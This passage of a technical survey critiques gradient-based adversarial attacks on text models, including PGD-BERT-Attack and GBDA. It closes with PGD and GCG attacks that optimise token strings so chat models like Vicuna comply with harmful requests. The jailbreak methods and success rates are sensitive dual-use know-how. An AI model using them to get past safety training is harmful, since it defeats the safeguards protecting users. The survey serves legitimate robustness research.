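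*WADBERT* (2026), which presents a detector of malicious web requests, includes tests with A2T-MLM, an attack that uses gradients only to rank the words to change and takes replacements from a masked language model. A2T-MLM had a higher success rate than TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE-R and a fourth black-box attack on both datasets. *WADBERT* suggests the gradient ranking as a possible explanation, but the attacks also differ in other ways. It also warns that high similarity scores don't guarantee that an altered request still has valid syntax or works as an attack.

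## Adding projected gradient descent to BERT-Attack: PGD-BERT-Attack

BERT-Attack finds replacement words by querying the victim model and never computes a gradient, so it seems natural to combine it with PGD. Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024) propose such a combination, PGD-BERT-Attack, in *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, and report that it outperforms BERT-Attack on every dataset they tried. But they don't explain how a gradient step becomes a change of words, so it is hard to tell what the attack they tested does.

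### The six steps

Waghela and colleagues had two complaints about BERT-Attack. It has a fixed budget, although some words matter more than others, and in their view it does not explicitly protect the meaning of the text. Their own attack has six steps:

1. Split the text into tokens and convert them to token numbers.
2. Compute the gradient of the victim's loss for the tokens, and update the tokens to raise the loss.
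3. Project the updated tokens onto a "perceptual space" defined by a pre-trained model, so that a reader will not notice the changes.
4. Penalise changes of meaning, measured by the cosine similarity between representations of the original and altered texts.
5. Give each token its own limit, depending on its importance, its meaning and its relevance to the context.
6. Repeat until the victim misclassifies the text, the result stops changing or the attack reaches a maximum number of rounds.

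The update in step 2 is

$$X' = \text{Clip}_\varepsilon\big(X + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_X J(\theta, X, y))\big).$$

Waghela and colleagues define $X$ as the original input tokens and $X'$ as the updated ones. $J$ is the loss of a BERT model with parameters $\theta$ on the true label $y$. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\text{Clip}_\varepsilon$ keeps the change within the limit $\varepsilon$.

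### Reported results

The tests cover four text-classification datasets and two sets of sentence pairs, SNLI and MNLI. For sentence pairs, the attack alters either the premise or the hypothesis. The "matched" MNLI pairs come from the same kinds of text as the training data, and the "mismatched" pairs from other kinds. Each cell of the table lists the result for PGD-BERT-Attack first, then BERT-Attack.

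| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 4.2% / 5.1% | 3.8% / 4.1% | 254 / 273 | 0.92 / 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.9% | 8.2% / 11.4% | 2.9% / 4.4% | 358 / 454 | 0.94 / 0.86 |
| AG News topics | 94.2% | 7.4% / 10.6% | 9.3% / 15.4% | 178 / 213 | 0.94 / 0.63 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 12.3% / 15.5% | 1.1% / 1.1% | 968 / 1,558 | 0.93 / 0.81 |
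| SNLI, hypothesis | 89.4% | 3.2% / 7.4% | 8.2% / 12.4% | 12 / 16 | 0.75 / 0.40 |
| SNLI, premise | 89.4% | 12.6% / 16.1% | 6.3% / 9.3% | 18 / 30 | 0.82 / 0.55 |
| MNLI matched, hypothesis | 85.1% | 5.3% / 7.9% | 7.4% / 8.8% | 12 / 19 | 0.72 / 0.55 |
| MNLI matched, premise | 85.1% | 10.8% / 11.9% | 6.7% / 7.9% | 21 / 44 | 0.87 / 0.68 |
| MNLI mismatched, hypothesis | 82.1% | 5.1% / 7.0% | 7.2% / 8.0% | 17 / 24 | 0.70 / 0.53 |
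| MNLI mismatched, premise | 82.1% | 10.6% / 13.7% | 7.0% / 7.1% | 28 / 43 | 0.79 / 0.69 |

(The original table has "79" for the similarity in the last row, presumably a misprint for 0.79.)

PGD-BERT-Attack did better than BERT-Attack in every comparison except the share of words changed on the fake-news data, where the two tied. Its lead in accuracy is modest. Its implied success rate is 95.6% on Yelp, compared with 94.7% for BERT-Attack, and 91.0% on IMDB, compared with 87.5%.

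The gains in similarity are much larger, but they may partly reflect a different way of measuring it. Li and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder for BERT-Attack. Waghela and colleagues describe their score as the cosine between two representations but don't name the model that produces them. Two encoders can give the same pair of texts quite different scores. On the fake-news data, both attacks changed 1.1% of the words, yet similarity was 0.93 for PGD-BERT-Attack and 0.81 for BERT-Attack. Better word choices or an encoder that gives higher scores could explain the difference.

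### What the update changes

Read literally, the formula adds $\alpha$ times a sign to token numbers, which have no gradient and no meaningful order. It makes more sense if $X$ stands for the embeddings, which do have gradients. But the sign function moves every coordinate by the same amount. With 768 coordinates and an $\alpha$ of 0.01, each word's embedding moves by $0.01 \times \sqrt{768}$, or about 0.28, whether or not the word matters to the prediction. Yelp reviews average 157 words, and the attack reportedly changes 3.8% of them, or about six, so some other part of the method must select those words. The separate limits in step 5 might do this, but Waghela and colleagues give no formula for them. T-PGD avoids this problem by scaling the gradient over the whole text.

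Third, $X$ could be a set of one-hot vectors. The sign function would then discard the sizes of the gradient's entries, which HotFlip uses to choose a replacement. If half of the 30,000 entries are positive, about 15,000 tokens tie as the best replacement.

Either continuous version also needs a way to convert the perturbed vectors back into words, which none of the six steps provides. The attacker could take the token with the nearest embedding, as in the block-sparse attack, or decode the vectors with a masked language model, as in T-PGD. The two methods lead to attacks that differ in success rate and in how much they damage the text.

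The formula also gives only one step, from the original text $X$ to $X'$, whereas PGD repeats the step. Waghela and colleagues say that the attack is iterative, so they probably intended the standard update for images, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) sets out. A program written from the formula could exceed the limit $\varepsilon$ if it clips each update around the latest point instead of the original. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, no step would be large enough to be clipped, and ten steps in the same direction would move a coordinate by 0.1, more than three times the limit.

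### An image network for text

Step 3 has a more basic problem. Waghela and colleagues give ResNet as an example of a model that could define the perceptual space, and they want the altered text to be "visually indistinguishable" from the original. But ResNet is an image-recognition network that takes a grid of pixels as input, so it can't process token numbers or BERT embeddings.

An attacker could turn both texts into pictures and compare those, although the description includes no such step. This would favour words that look alike. "Good" would be close to "goad" but far from "excellent", so the projection would work against the similarity penalty in step 4. The projection step probably comes from work on images and was probably never adapted to text by the researchers. Nobody can implement it without knowing what the allowed set is and how to find the nearest point in it.

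The similarity penalty is easier to reconstruct. One way to write it would be

$$J(\theta, X', y) - \lambda\big(1 - \cos(h(X), h(X'))\big),$$

where $h$ turns a text into a single vector and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a smooth $h$, the penalty has no effect on the first step. The cosine is at its maximum when the two texts are identical, so its gradient there is zero. The penalty starts to influence the direction only once the text has moved, which means that it would do nothing at all in the single-step version of the formula.

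It is unclear even whether the adaptive limits in step 5 should be larger or smaller for important words. A larger limit would make the attack stronger, and a smaller one would better preserve the meaning. Waghela and colleagues describe the adaptation differently when they discuss the results. If the victim gives "the desired incorrect output", the attack keeps the current perturbation, and otherwise it adjusts the perturbation to steer the prediction towards that output. Such an attack aims for a particular wrong label, whereas the update formula only raises the loss on the true label. In the conclusion they list an adaptive perturbation threshold as future work, so it is unclear whether the tested program had one.

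The method and experiments sections also don't give values for $\alpha$, $\varepsilon$, the penalty weight or the maximum number of rounds, so another researcher would have to guess them.

### What BERT-Attack does and doesn't do

Waghela and colleagues describe BERT-Attack as gradient-based in one passage, but in another they correctly say that it relies on masked language modelling, which they treat as a shortcoming and propose to fix with gradients. Li and colleagues compare their ranking of words with the gradient calculation in image attacks, because both are used to find the most damaging changes, and this comparison may have caused the confusion.

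BERT-Attack takes some account of meaning, so the complaint that it ignores meaning is only partly fair. Li and colleagues leave the original word in place when they generate candidates, and they use a similarity threshold to filter out altered texts that differ too much from the original. However, they do not run a sentence encoder during the search, which saves time. An attack that considered similarity at every step could well produce better texts.

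### Baselines from another paper

A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same texts, against the same fine-tuned BERT, and count changes by the same rules. Waghela and colleagues appear to have copied nearly all their BERT-Attack figures from Li and colleagues' paper. Every accuracy, share of changed words, query count and similarity score in the table above matches the 2020 results. The figures for the older genetic algorithm, the other attack in the comparison, match too.

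The one exception concerns a variant of BERT-Attack that drops the less likely of the $K$ candidates for each word. Li and colleagues tested this variant only on IMDB. Waghela and colleagues add a result for AG News, where accuracy under attack rose from 10.6% to 14.4% and the number of queries fell from 213 to 202. They may have run BERT-Attack themselves for this test, but if so, they don't explain why the row beside it, with a fixed $K$, still has the 2020 figures.

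The victim models' accuracy before the attack also matches in every case, as expected if both groups used the same fine-tuned models and the same texts. If Waghela and colleagues fine-tuned BERT themselves, their models would be very unlikely to match to a tenth of a point on every dataset. In that case, the starting accuracies almost certainly come from the 2020 paper too, and the starting accuracies of the models they attacked are unknown.

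The fake-news datasets may even contain different texts. Li and colleagues used a set from the Kaggle Fake News Challenge. Waghela and colleagues describe a Kaggle set in two files, with 23,502 fake articles and 21,417 true ones, which seems to be a different collection. If so, comparing an accuracy of 12.3% on one with 15.5% on the other would be a poor way to judge which attack is stronger.

The comparison also omits TextFooler, the strongest attack on SNLI hypotheses in Li and colleagues' table. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 4.0%, compared with 7.4% for BERT-Attack. PGD-BERT-Attack's 3.2% is therefore 4.2 points lower than BERT-Attack's result but only 0.8 points lower than TextFooler's. The paper also cites neither T-PGD nor TextGrad, both of which had already applied PGD to BERT classifiers.

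Rerunning BERT-Attack would have been possible, because Li and colleagues released their code and TextAttack, a public library of attacks on text models, includes its own version. That version combines a greedy search over important words with a Universal Sentence Encoder check. Its documentation describes it as "super slow" and suggests using fewer candidates, so a full comparison would have taken some time.

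### The transfer claim

Waghela and colleagues also claim that their adversarial texts transfer better to other models. They launched the attack on a larger BERT, on an LSTM and on ESIM, an older network for sentence pairs. PGD-BERT-Attack lowered the larger BERT's accuracy to 6.1% on Yelp, 9.7% on IMDB and 11.4% on MNLI, compared with 8.2%, 12.4% and 13.2% for BERT-Attack. PGD-BERT-Attack also did better on the LSTM and ESIM, but by smaller margins.

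The figures for BERT-Attack come from a table in which Li and colleagues attack each of these models directly, with access to its logits. They tested transfer in a separate experiment. The larger BERT had an accuracy of 86% on IMDB reviews that BERT-Attack had altered to fool the smaller BERT, compared with 12.4% under a direct attack. If PGD-BERT-Attack was also launched directly on each model, as the description suggests, its results show that it works on several architectures, but not whether its texts transfer between them.

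### How much of the gap could be chance

Waghela and colleagues tested 1,000 texts per task, and another random sample of 1,000 would have given slightly different results. If two attacks leave accuracies of $p_1$ and $p_2$ on separate samples of $n$ texts each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For Yelp, with accuracies of 0.042 and 0.051, the standard error of the difference is about 0.94 percentage points, so the gap of 0.9 points is about one standard error. Two equally strong attacks would differ by at least that much in roughly a third of such experiments. For the gap to reach two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously, each attack would have to be tested on about 4,400 of the 38,000 texts in Yelp's test set.

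The 3.2-point gap on IMDB is about 2.4 standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap is about 2.5 standard errors on AG News and 2.1 on the fake-news data. On the sentence pairs, the gaps range from 0.8 to 4.2 standard errors. None of the six gaps in the supposed transfer tests reaches 2 standard errors.

This calculation assumes independent samples, but the two attacks may have been run on the same texts, since Waghela and colleagues used 1,000 examples from the same test splits as the earlier work. On Yelp, BERT still classified 42 texts correctly after PGD-BERT-Attack and 51 after BERT-Attack. If the 42 were all among the 51, the new attack would have succeeded on every text that BERT-Attack did, plus nine more. If two equally strong attacks disagreed on nine texts, the same attack would succeed on all nine less than 1% of the time. If the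 two groups of texts barely overlapped, the evidence would be about as weak as in the first calculation. Checking the overlap would require results for individual texts, but the paper reports only totals.

PGD-BERT-Attack does better in all ten comparisons in the main table, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The more serious doubts are about whether the two attacks were tested under the same conditions, which a standard error can't show. If they were run against different victim models or under different rules for an acceptable text, a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of a gap that partly reflects those differences.

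The gap in accuracy is exactly 3.2 points on IMDB, AG News and the fake-news data. This is odd, because with standard errors between 1.3 and 1.5 points, three such gaps would normally differ by a point or more. It may be a coincidence, and Waghela and colleagues do not comment on it.

### A version that could work

The program probably kept BERT-Attack's list of words from a masked language model, although the six steps don't include one. In the experiments, Waghela and colleagues vary $K$ for their own attack as well as for BERT-Attack, and an attack that only moved embeddings would have no $K$ to vary. On IMDB, dropping the less likely candidates raised accuracy under PGD-BERT-Attack from 8.2% to 9.4% and cut the queries from 358 to 340. On AG News, accuracy rose from 7.4% to 8.7%, and the queries fell from 178 to 169.

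On the most charitable reading, PGD-BERT-Attack is BERT-Attack with gradients added to the search. The masked language model proposes $K$ candidates for each word. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss at each word's embedding to decide which words to replace, and perhaps which candidates to try first. Each replacement must pass a similarity check, and the attacker then computes a new gradient on the altered text. Every text in this search consists of real words, so the attacker never has to convert vectors back to words. This would be a sensible attack, close to A2T-MLM, but it would hardly be PGD, since the search doesn't move continuously and has no projection.

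The query counts only partly fit this reading. BERT-Attack ranks words by masking them, which takes one query per word. On Yelp this would account for about 157 of its 273 queries, leaving 116 for testing replacements. On the fake-news data, where texts average 885 words, it would leave 673 of 1,558. A gradient ranks all the words in one forward and one backward pass, so an otherwise identical attack should need about 120 queries on Yelp and 670 on fake news. Waghela and colleagues report 254 and 968. Their program may still mask every word, test more replacements or count gradient steps as queries. *WADBERT* warns that query counts for gradient-based and black-box attacks are not directly comparable, and it isn't clear what Waghela and colleagues count as a query.

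The missing details may be in the final version of the paper, which could differ from this one. The catalogue entry lists this as the version before peer review and notes that the paper had been accepted by the 4th IEEE ASIANCON, held in India in August 2024. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (Waghela, Sen and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate attack rather than a revision of PGD-BERT-Attack.

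The 2024 account of the experiments includes no code or examples of altered texts. The code would show what $X$ is and how the program chooses words. Rerunning both attacks on the same 1,000 texts and the same victim model, with one encoder scoring all the results, would test the claimed lead. Replacing the gradient ranking with BERT-Attack's masking, and changing nothing else, would then show how much the gradient contributes. Waghela and colleagues did not remove any part of their method to measure its effect, so even if the lead is real, it could come from the similarity penalty or the adaptive limits.

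People would also have to read the altered texts to check that the original labels still fit, which Waghela and colleagues leave to future work. In the T-PGD and TextGrad studies, readers often disagreed with the original labels of texts that had been counted as successful attacks, and a similarity score of 0.94 can't rule out the same problem here.

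## Optimising token probabilities without projection: GBDA

The papers on the block-sparse attack, T-PGD and TextGrad all compare their results with the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA). Chuan Guo and colleagues at Facebook AI Research introduced it in 2021 in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. Like TextGrad, GBDA adjusts token probabilities and then samples texts from them. But it needs no projection, because a softmax turns any list of numbers into valid probabilities. It also has no candidate lists, so any token in the vocabulary can appear at any position.

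### Scores, probabilities and samples

For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the attacker keeps a matrix $\Theta$ with $n$ rows and $V$ columns. Row $i$ holds a score for each vocabulary token at position $i$, and $\pi_i = \text{Softmax}(\Theta_i)$ converts these scores into probabilities. The original token's score starts at 12 or 15, and all the others start at 0.

The aim is to find probabilities whose texts tend to fool the victim. During optimisation, GBDA replaces each random draw with a differentiable approximation, the Gumbel-softmax sample:

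$$\tilde\pi_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}.$$

Each $g_{ij}$ is random noise, equal to $-\log(-\log u)$ for $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and $T$ is a temperature. The victim receives an average of the token embeddings, weighted by $\tilde\pi_{ij}$. The token with the highest noisy score gets the largest weight, and this is token $j$ with probability $\pi_{ij}$. The temperature affects only how much weight the other tokens keep.

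Suppose one position has four possible tokens, and the noise happens to favour "plot".

| Token | Score | Probability | Noise | Noisy score | Weight at $T=5$ | Weight at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| story | 2 | 0.64 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.29 | 0.007 |
| plot | 1 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.32 | 0.993 |
| tale | 0 | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |
| film | −1 | 0.03 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.17 | below 0.001 |

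The victim processes a mixture of all four words that corresponds to no text at the high temperature, and something very close to "plot" at the low temperature. But low temperatures make the gradients erratic. The derivative of a token's weight $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)/T$. At $T = 0.1$, this is 2.5 when two tokens tie for the lead and below 0.001 when one leads by a point. Guo and colleagues don't give the temperature they used.

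### Three losses

GBDA minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[\ell(\tilde\pi)\big] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\big(1 - R(x, \tilde\pi)\big).$$

The misclassification loss $\ell$ is TextGrad's margin loss with a constant $\kappa$ of 3, 5 or 10 added inside the maximum. It falls to zero only when a wrong label leads the correct one by at least $\kappa$, which should leave some room for error when real words replace the blends.

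The fluency loss is the negative log-likelihood under a causal language model, which predicts each token from those before it:

$$\text{NLL}(\tilde\pi) = -\sum_i \sum_j \tilde\pi_{ij} \log p(j \mid \tilde\pi_1, \dots, \tilde\pi_{i-1}).$$

If a position has weights of 0.3 on "story" and 0.7 on "plot", and their negative log-probabilities are 4.0 and 5.0, the position contributes 4.7 to the loss. The language model must share the victim's vocabulary, so Guo and colleagues had to train one specially for BERT. Without this loss, an attack on GPT-2 changed "accession talks" to "accessrage negotiations".

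The similarity term uses BERTScore, which compares tokens through vectors that depend on their context:

$$R(x, x') = \sum_i w_i \max_j v_i^\top v'_j.$$

For each original token's vector $v_i$, it takes the best match among the new text's vectors $v'_j$. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for rare words. GBDA imposes all these requirements as penalties, so it has no fixed limit on the number of words it may change.

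Guo and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ to 1, choose $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ between 20 and 200, and run Adam for 100 steps with 10 samples per step and a learning rate of 0.3. Adam changes a score by about the learning rate at each step when the score's gradient keeps the same sign. If a replacement's score rises while the original's falls, the gap between them shrinks by about 0.6 per step, so an initial gap of 12 closes in about 20 steps.

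The attacker then draws up to 100 real texts from the probabilities $\pi_i$ and stops at the first that fools the victim. Even if only 3% of the texts were adversarial, 100 draws would include one about 95% of the time. The whole attack took about 20 seconds per text.

Sampled tokens can also change when the victim model's tokeniser splits the finished text. For example, "jui" and "cy" form "juicy", which the tokeniser may split into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after tokenising the texts again.

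### Results on BERT, GPT-2 and XLM

The original experiments attacked BERT, GPT-2 and the multilingual transformer XLM, using 1,000 test texts per task. DBPedia is a set of encyclopedia texts sorted by topic. Each model's column gives accuracy before and after the attack, and similarity is the Universal Sentence Encoder score.

| Dataset | BERT | Similarity | GPT-2 | Similarity | XLM | Similarity |
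|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 99.2% → 7.1% | 0.80 | 99.2% → 5.2% | 0.91 | 99.1% → 7.6% | 0.80 |
| AG News | 95.1% → 2.5% | 0.82 | 94.8% → 6.6% | 0.90 | 94.4% → 5.4% | 0.87 |
| Yelp | 97.3% → 4.7% | 0.92 | 97.8% → 2.9% | 0.94 | 96.3% → 3.4% | 0.93 |
| IMDB | 93.0% → 3.0% | 0.92 | 93.8% → 7.6% | 0.98 | 87.6% → 0.1% | 0.97 |
| MNLI, hypothesis | 84.6% → 7.1% | 0.87 | 81.7% → 2.8% | 0.82 | 76.9% → 1.3% | 0.74 |
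| MNLI, premise | 84.6% → 10.2% | 0.92 | 81.7% → 11.0% | 0.88 | 76.9% → 8.4% | 0.80 |

The BERT results imply success rates between 88% and 97%. The paper doesn't label its two MNLI figures, but the hypothesis figure probably comes first, because its BERT-Attack results follow that order. Sadrizadeh and colleagues listed the GPT-2 pair in the reverse order. If that was a mistake, their block-sparse attack beat GBDA in all four comparisons rather than three.

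The experiments did not include human readers, though some of the published examples needed people to check whether the original label still applied. One MNLI premise says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official criteria "where available". The hypothesis, that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum, contradicts it. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the victim model switched to entailment, a label many readers would agree with.

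### Drawing texts for another model

Once the attacker has optimised $\Theta$ on one model, drawing more texts takes almost no compute. Guo and colleagues optimised it on GPT-2 and tried up to 1,000 draws on each of four other classifiers, which returned only a label. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy after the attack. Dashes mark combinations for which the paper gives no result.

| Victim | AG News | Yelp | IMDB | MNLI, hypothesis | MNLI, premise |
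|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8.8% | 2.6% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 10.8% |
| ALBERT | 7.5% | 5.9% | 13.1% | – | – |
| RoBERTa | 10.7% | – | 17.4% | 4.1% | 15.1% |
| XLNet | – | – | 12.1% | 3.9% | 13.7% |

On Yelp and MNLI hypotheses, the transfer attack left BERT with lower accuracy than the white-box attack did, although the attacker could not see BERT's gradients. The transfer attack had ten times as many draws, and it changed the texts more. Its similarity scores were 0.83 on Yelp and 0.75 on MNLI hypotheses, compared with 0.92 and 0.87 for the white-box attack. A test on AG News showed the same trade-off. Lowering $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ changed the texts more, but the attack then needed fewer queries to fool other models.

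GBDA also reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News further than BERT-Attack did (to 8.8% against 10.6%), using 107 queries per text instead of 213. But the BERT-Attack figures match those Li and colleagues published in 2020 for a BERT model that started at 94.2% accuracy, whereas the one GBDA attacked started at 95.1%. The two attacks were therefore probably tested on different models.

### Softmax and projection compared

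Because a softmax never produces exact zeros, small probabilities add up over a whole vocabulary. With BERT's 30,000 tokens and a starting score of 12 for the original token and 0 for the others, each other token has a probability of about 0.0005%, but together they have 15.6%. A 20-token sentence drawn before any optimisation would therefore have about three random replacements. A starting score of 15 lowers the combined probability to 0.9%. With either starting score, projecting the scores onto the simplex would give the original token a weight of 1 and every other token a weight of 0.

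The softmax also weakens the gradient for unlikely tokens. If $G_{ij}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight $\tilde\pi_{ij}$, the derivative with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Theta_{ij}} = \frac{\tilde\pi_{ij}}{T}\Big(G_{ij} - \sum_k \tilde\pi_{ik} G_{ik}\Big).$$

A promising token with a weight near zero thus gets almost no gradient, though Adam partly compensates by rescaling each coordinate. In PGD on the simplex, the update uses $G_{ij}$ directly, so a token whose weight the projection has set to zero can regain weight in a single step if its gradient is strong enough.

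A low temperature doesn't concentrate the probabilities either. As Geisler and colleagues point out, Gumbel-softmax samples can each lie close to a single token even when the underlying distribution is spread out. If four tokens have a probability of 0.25 each, a sample at $T = 0.1$ will usually be close to one of them, but which one varies between draws. GBDA samples each position independently, so it may also combine replacements that work separately but fail together. Projection can sharply reduce the number of possible tokens. In one run on the generative model Falcon, Geisler and colleagues' PGD attack reduced it from about 65,000 per position to about 10.

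GBDA's matrix is also large. An AG News text of 43 tokens needs about 1.3 million scores with BERT's vocabulary, while TextGrad with 50 candidates per word would need about 2,200 variables. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this is excessive, since most attacks change only a few tokens. They also note that GBDA can't insert or delete tokens. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) repeat that criticism but still choose GBDA as a baseline for attacks on models that outline objects in images in response to a written query. They prefer it to ARCA, another gradient attack, because it has a similarity term.

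### Why GBDA's score changes from paper to paper

Three later results give very different impressions of GBDA's strength.

| Test | Victim | Access | Goal | Limits | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues (T-PGD) | BERT, SST-2 | Predicted label only | Wrong label | Not stated | 57.19% |
| Hou and colleagues (TextGrad) | BERT, SST-2 | Parameters and gradients | Wrong label | 100 steps, no word limit | 85.70% |
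| Geisler and colleagues | Vicuna 1.3, a 2023 chat model | Parameters and gradients | Agreement to a harmful request | 60 seconds | 40% |

The two SST-2 results differ most clearly in GBDA's access to the victim model. Yuan and colleagues list GBDA as an attack with access only to the victim's label, but don't say which model supplied the gradients or how many texts the attacker could sample. GBDA's success rates against BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet all fell between 54% and 58%, as one might expect if the texts for all four came from the same source model. The changes were substantial, with similarity averaging 0.64 and 44.98% of the text changed against XLNet. In Hou and colleagues' test, GBDA could use BERT's own gradients and was exempt from the 25% limit on changed words.

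But differences in access to the model can't explain all the variation. On AG News, GBDA fooled BERT on 77.66% of texts in Yuan and colleagues' label-only test, but on only 70.28% in Hou and colleagues' white-box test. The similarity weight may be one reason. Hou and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ to 50 for SST-2 and MNLI, but to 200 for the other datasets because smaller values produced very poor texts. The original success rate of about 97% on AG News may come from a lower weight, but Guo and colleagues don't report the value they chose for each dataset.

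GBDA's success also depends on how the victim was trained. In Hou and colleagues' tests on SST-2, GBDA succeeded on between 67% and 87% of texts against five of the six hardened versions of BERT, but on only 27.71% against the sixth, which used a defence called ASCC. That classifier was not robust in general, since TextGrad fooled it on 92.00% of texts and even TextFooler fooled it on 83.46%. Yang, Liu and He (2024) explain in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* that ASCC trains on combinations of synonyms' embeddings. GBDA computes its gradients at similar combinations, whereas TextGrad uses real words, which could explain the gap. A researcher who tested ASCC with GBDA alone would badly overestimate its protection. Yang and colleagues test their own defence with GBDA and three other attacks.

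The Vicuna result comes from a different task, in which the attacker adds a string of tokens to a harmful request so that the model starts to comply. The string doesn't have to resemble any original text, which makes the task easier than altering a review. But the string has to make a whole sequence of reply tokens likely, while an attack on a classifier only has to raise one logit above another.

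The 60-second limit was not very strict. At the reported 29.3 iterations per second, GBDA could run about 1,760 iterations, compared with 100 in the original experiments. Geisler and colleagues' PGD attack reached 87% in the same time. They also tried 256 configurations of GBDA, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain GBDA's weaker result. They attribute most of PGD's advantage to the choice of relaxation, which is consistent with the weaknesses of the softmax.

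Geisler and colleagues conclude that GBDA can hardly fool such models, which seems too harsh given its 40% success rate. They base this conclusion on the probability of the exact reply the attacker wanted, which GBDA barely raised, whereas the success rate is measured by matching patterns in the model's actual replies.

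## Projected gradient descent on generative language models

Geisler and colleagues tested GBDA on Vicuna, where it did poorly, and proposed a form of PGD instead. Like GBDA, their attack optimises weights over the whole vocabulary, but it keeps them valid with the simplex projection rather than a softmax.

A generative language model has no fixed set of labels, so the attacker picks a reply in advance and looks for text that makes the model likely to give it. Part of the prompt is fixed, and the attacker may choose the tokens at the remaining, free positions. If $c$ is the fixed part, $X$ the matrix of weights for the free positions and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the chosen reply, the loss is

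$$\ell(X) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid c, X, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Every gradient step updates all the free positions at once. After the simplex projection, a second projection limits how widely each position's weights spread over tokens.

### Keeping the weights close to one token

To measure the spread, Geisler and colleagues use the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights:

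$$G(p) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2.$$

The Gini index is the probability that two tokens drawn independently from the weights will differ. It is 0 if one token has all the weight. For weights of (0.7, 0.3) it is 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42, and for (0.8, 0.2) it is 0.32. Ten tokens with equal weights have an index of 0.9. A low index means the blend is already close to a real token, so less changes when the attacker replaces it with that token. Geisler and colleagues call the step an entropy projection because the Gini index belongs to a family of entropy measures.

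The geometry is easiest to see with three tokens, where the simplex is a triangle. Weights with the same Gini index have the same sum of squares, so they lie at the same distance from the origin, on a sphere. The sphere cuts the plane of the triangle in a circle around the triangle's centre. Weights inside the circle are too spread out, and the projection pushes them straight outwards, away from the centre, until they reach it. If $n$ tokens have weights above zero and the highest permitted index is $G$, the radius is

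$$r = \sqrt{1 - G - \tfrac{1}{n}}.$$

The weights (0.7, 0.3) are 0.28 from the centre, (0.5, 0.5). A limit of 0.32 gives a radius of 0.42, which is 1.5 times that distance. Each weight therefore moves from 0.2 to 0.3 away from 0.5, giving (0.8, 0.2).

With more tokens, the outward push can move a point outside the simplex. Under the same limit, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) moves to about (0.67, 0.47, −0.13). Projecting onto the simplex again gives (0.6, 0.4, 0), whose index of 0.48 is still above the limit. A second round would give (0.8, 0.2, 0). Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that one round doesn't guarantee meeting the limit, but they expect repeated rounds to reach it during the attack.

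The push always favours the leading token, however small its lead. It would also move (0.51, 0.49) to (0.8, 0.2), even though the gradient has barely separated the two tokens. A strict limit could therefore commit the attack to a poor token too early. The attack introduces the limit gradually so that the gradient has some time to separate the candidates first.

### PGD against GCG

The main competing method was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Like HotFlip, it uses gradients to shortlist single-token swaps. It then runs forward passes on the resulting texts and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

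Geisler and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 prompts and three seven-billion-parameter models from 2023, Vicuna 1.3 and two versions of Falcon. On Vicuna, with 60 seconds per prompt, PGD succeeded 87% of the time, GCG 83%, and GBDA 40%. The standard error of the four-point gap between PGD and GCG is about five points, so the two were practically level. GBDA trailed both by too much for chance to explain the difference.

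In one minute, PGD completed about 1,700 steps (28.2 per second) and GCG about 18 (0.3 per second). A GCG step takes longer because the attacker has to run the model on every text in the shortlist, whereas a PGD step needs a gradient and a single check of the resulting tokens. Geisler and colleagues found that PGD could match GCG's results with as little as a tenth of the computation.

The times are averages, since PGD attacked 25 prompts in parallel and the researchers divided the total time by 25. At 60 seconds per prompt, a batch would have taken 25 minutes. Running prompts in parallel suits a developer who wants to test a model on thousands of them, but the averages don't show that PGD would finish a single prompt sooner. The researchers also tuned PGD and GBDA on Vicuna, apparently with half of the test prompts, so the Vicuna results may overstate how well both attacks work.

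The success rates are the weakest part of the evidence, because pattern matching doesn't measure whether a reply contains anything useful. A reply that begins by agreeing but then offers nothing of substance may count as a success.

To find out where the gain over GBDA came from, Geisler and colleagues removed the entropy projection and the mechanism that fades tokens in and out to vary the number of free positions. With neither part, the average loss was 0.092. It fell to 0.085 with the fading mechanism alone and to 0.078 with both. By the paper's formula, the attack made the chosen reply about 91% likely without the two parts and 92% likely with them. Since the two parts add so little, the researchers credit most of the gain to the choice of relaxation.

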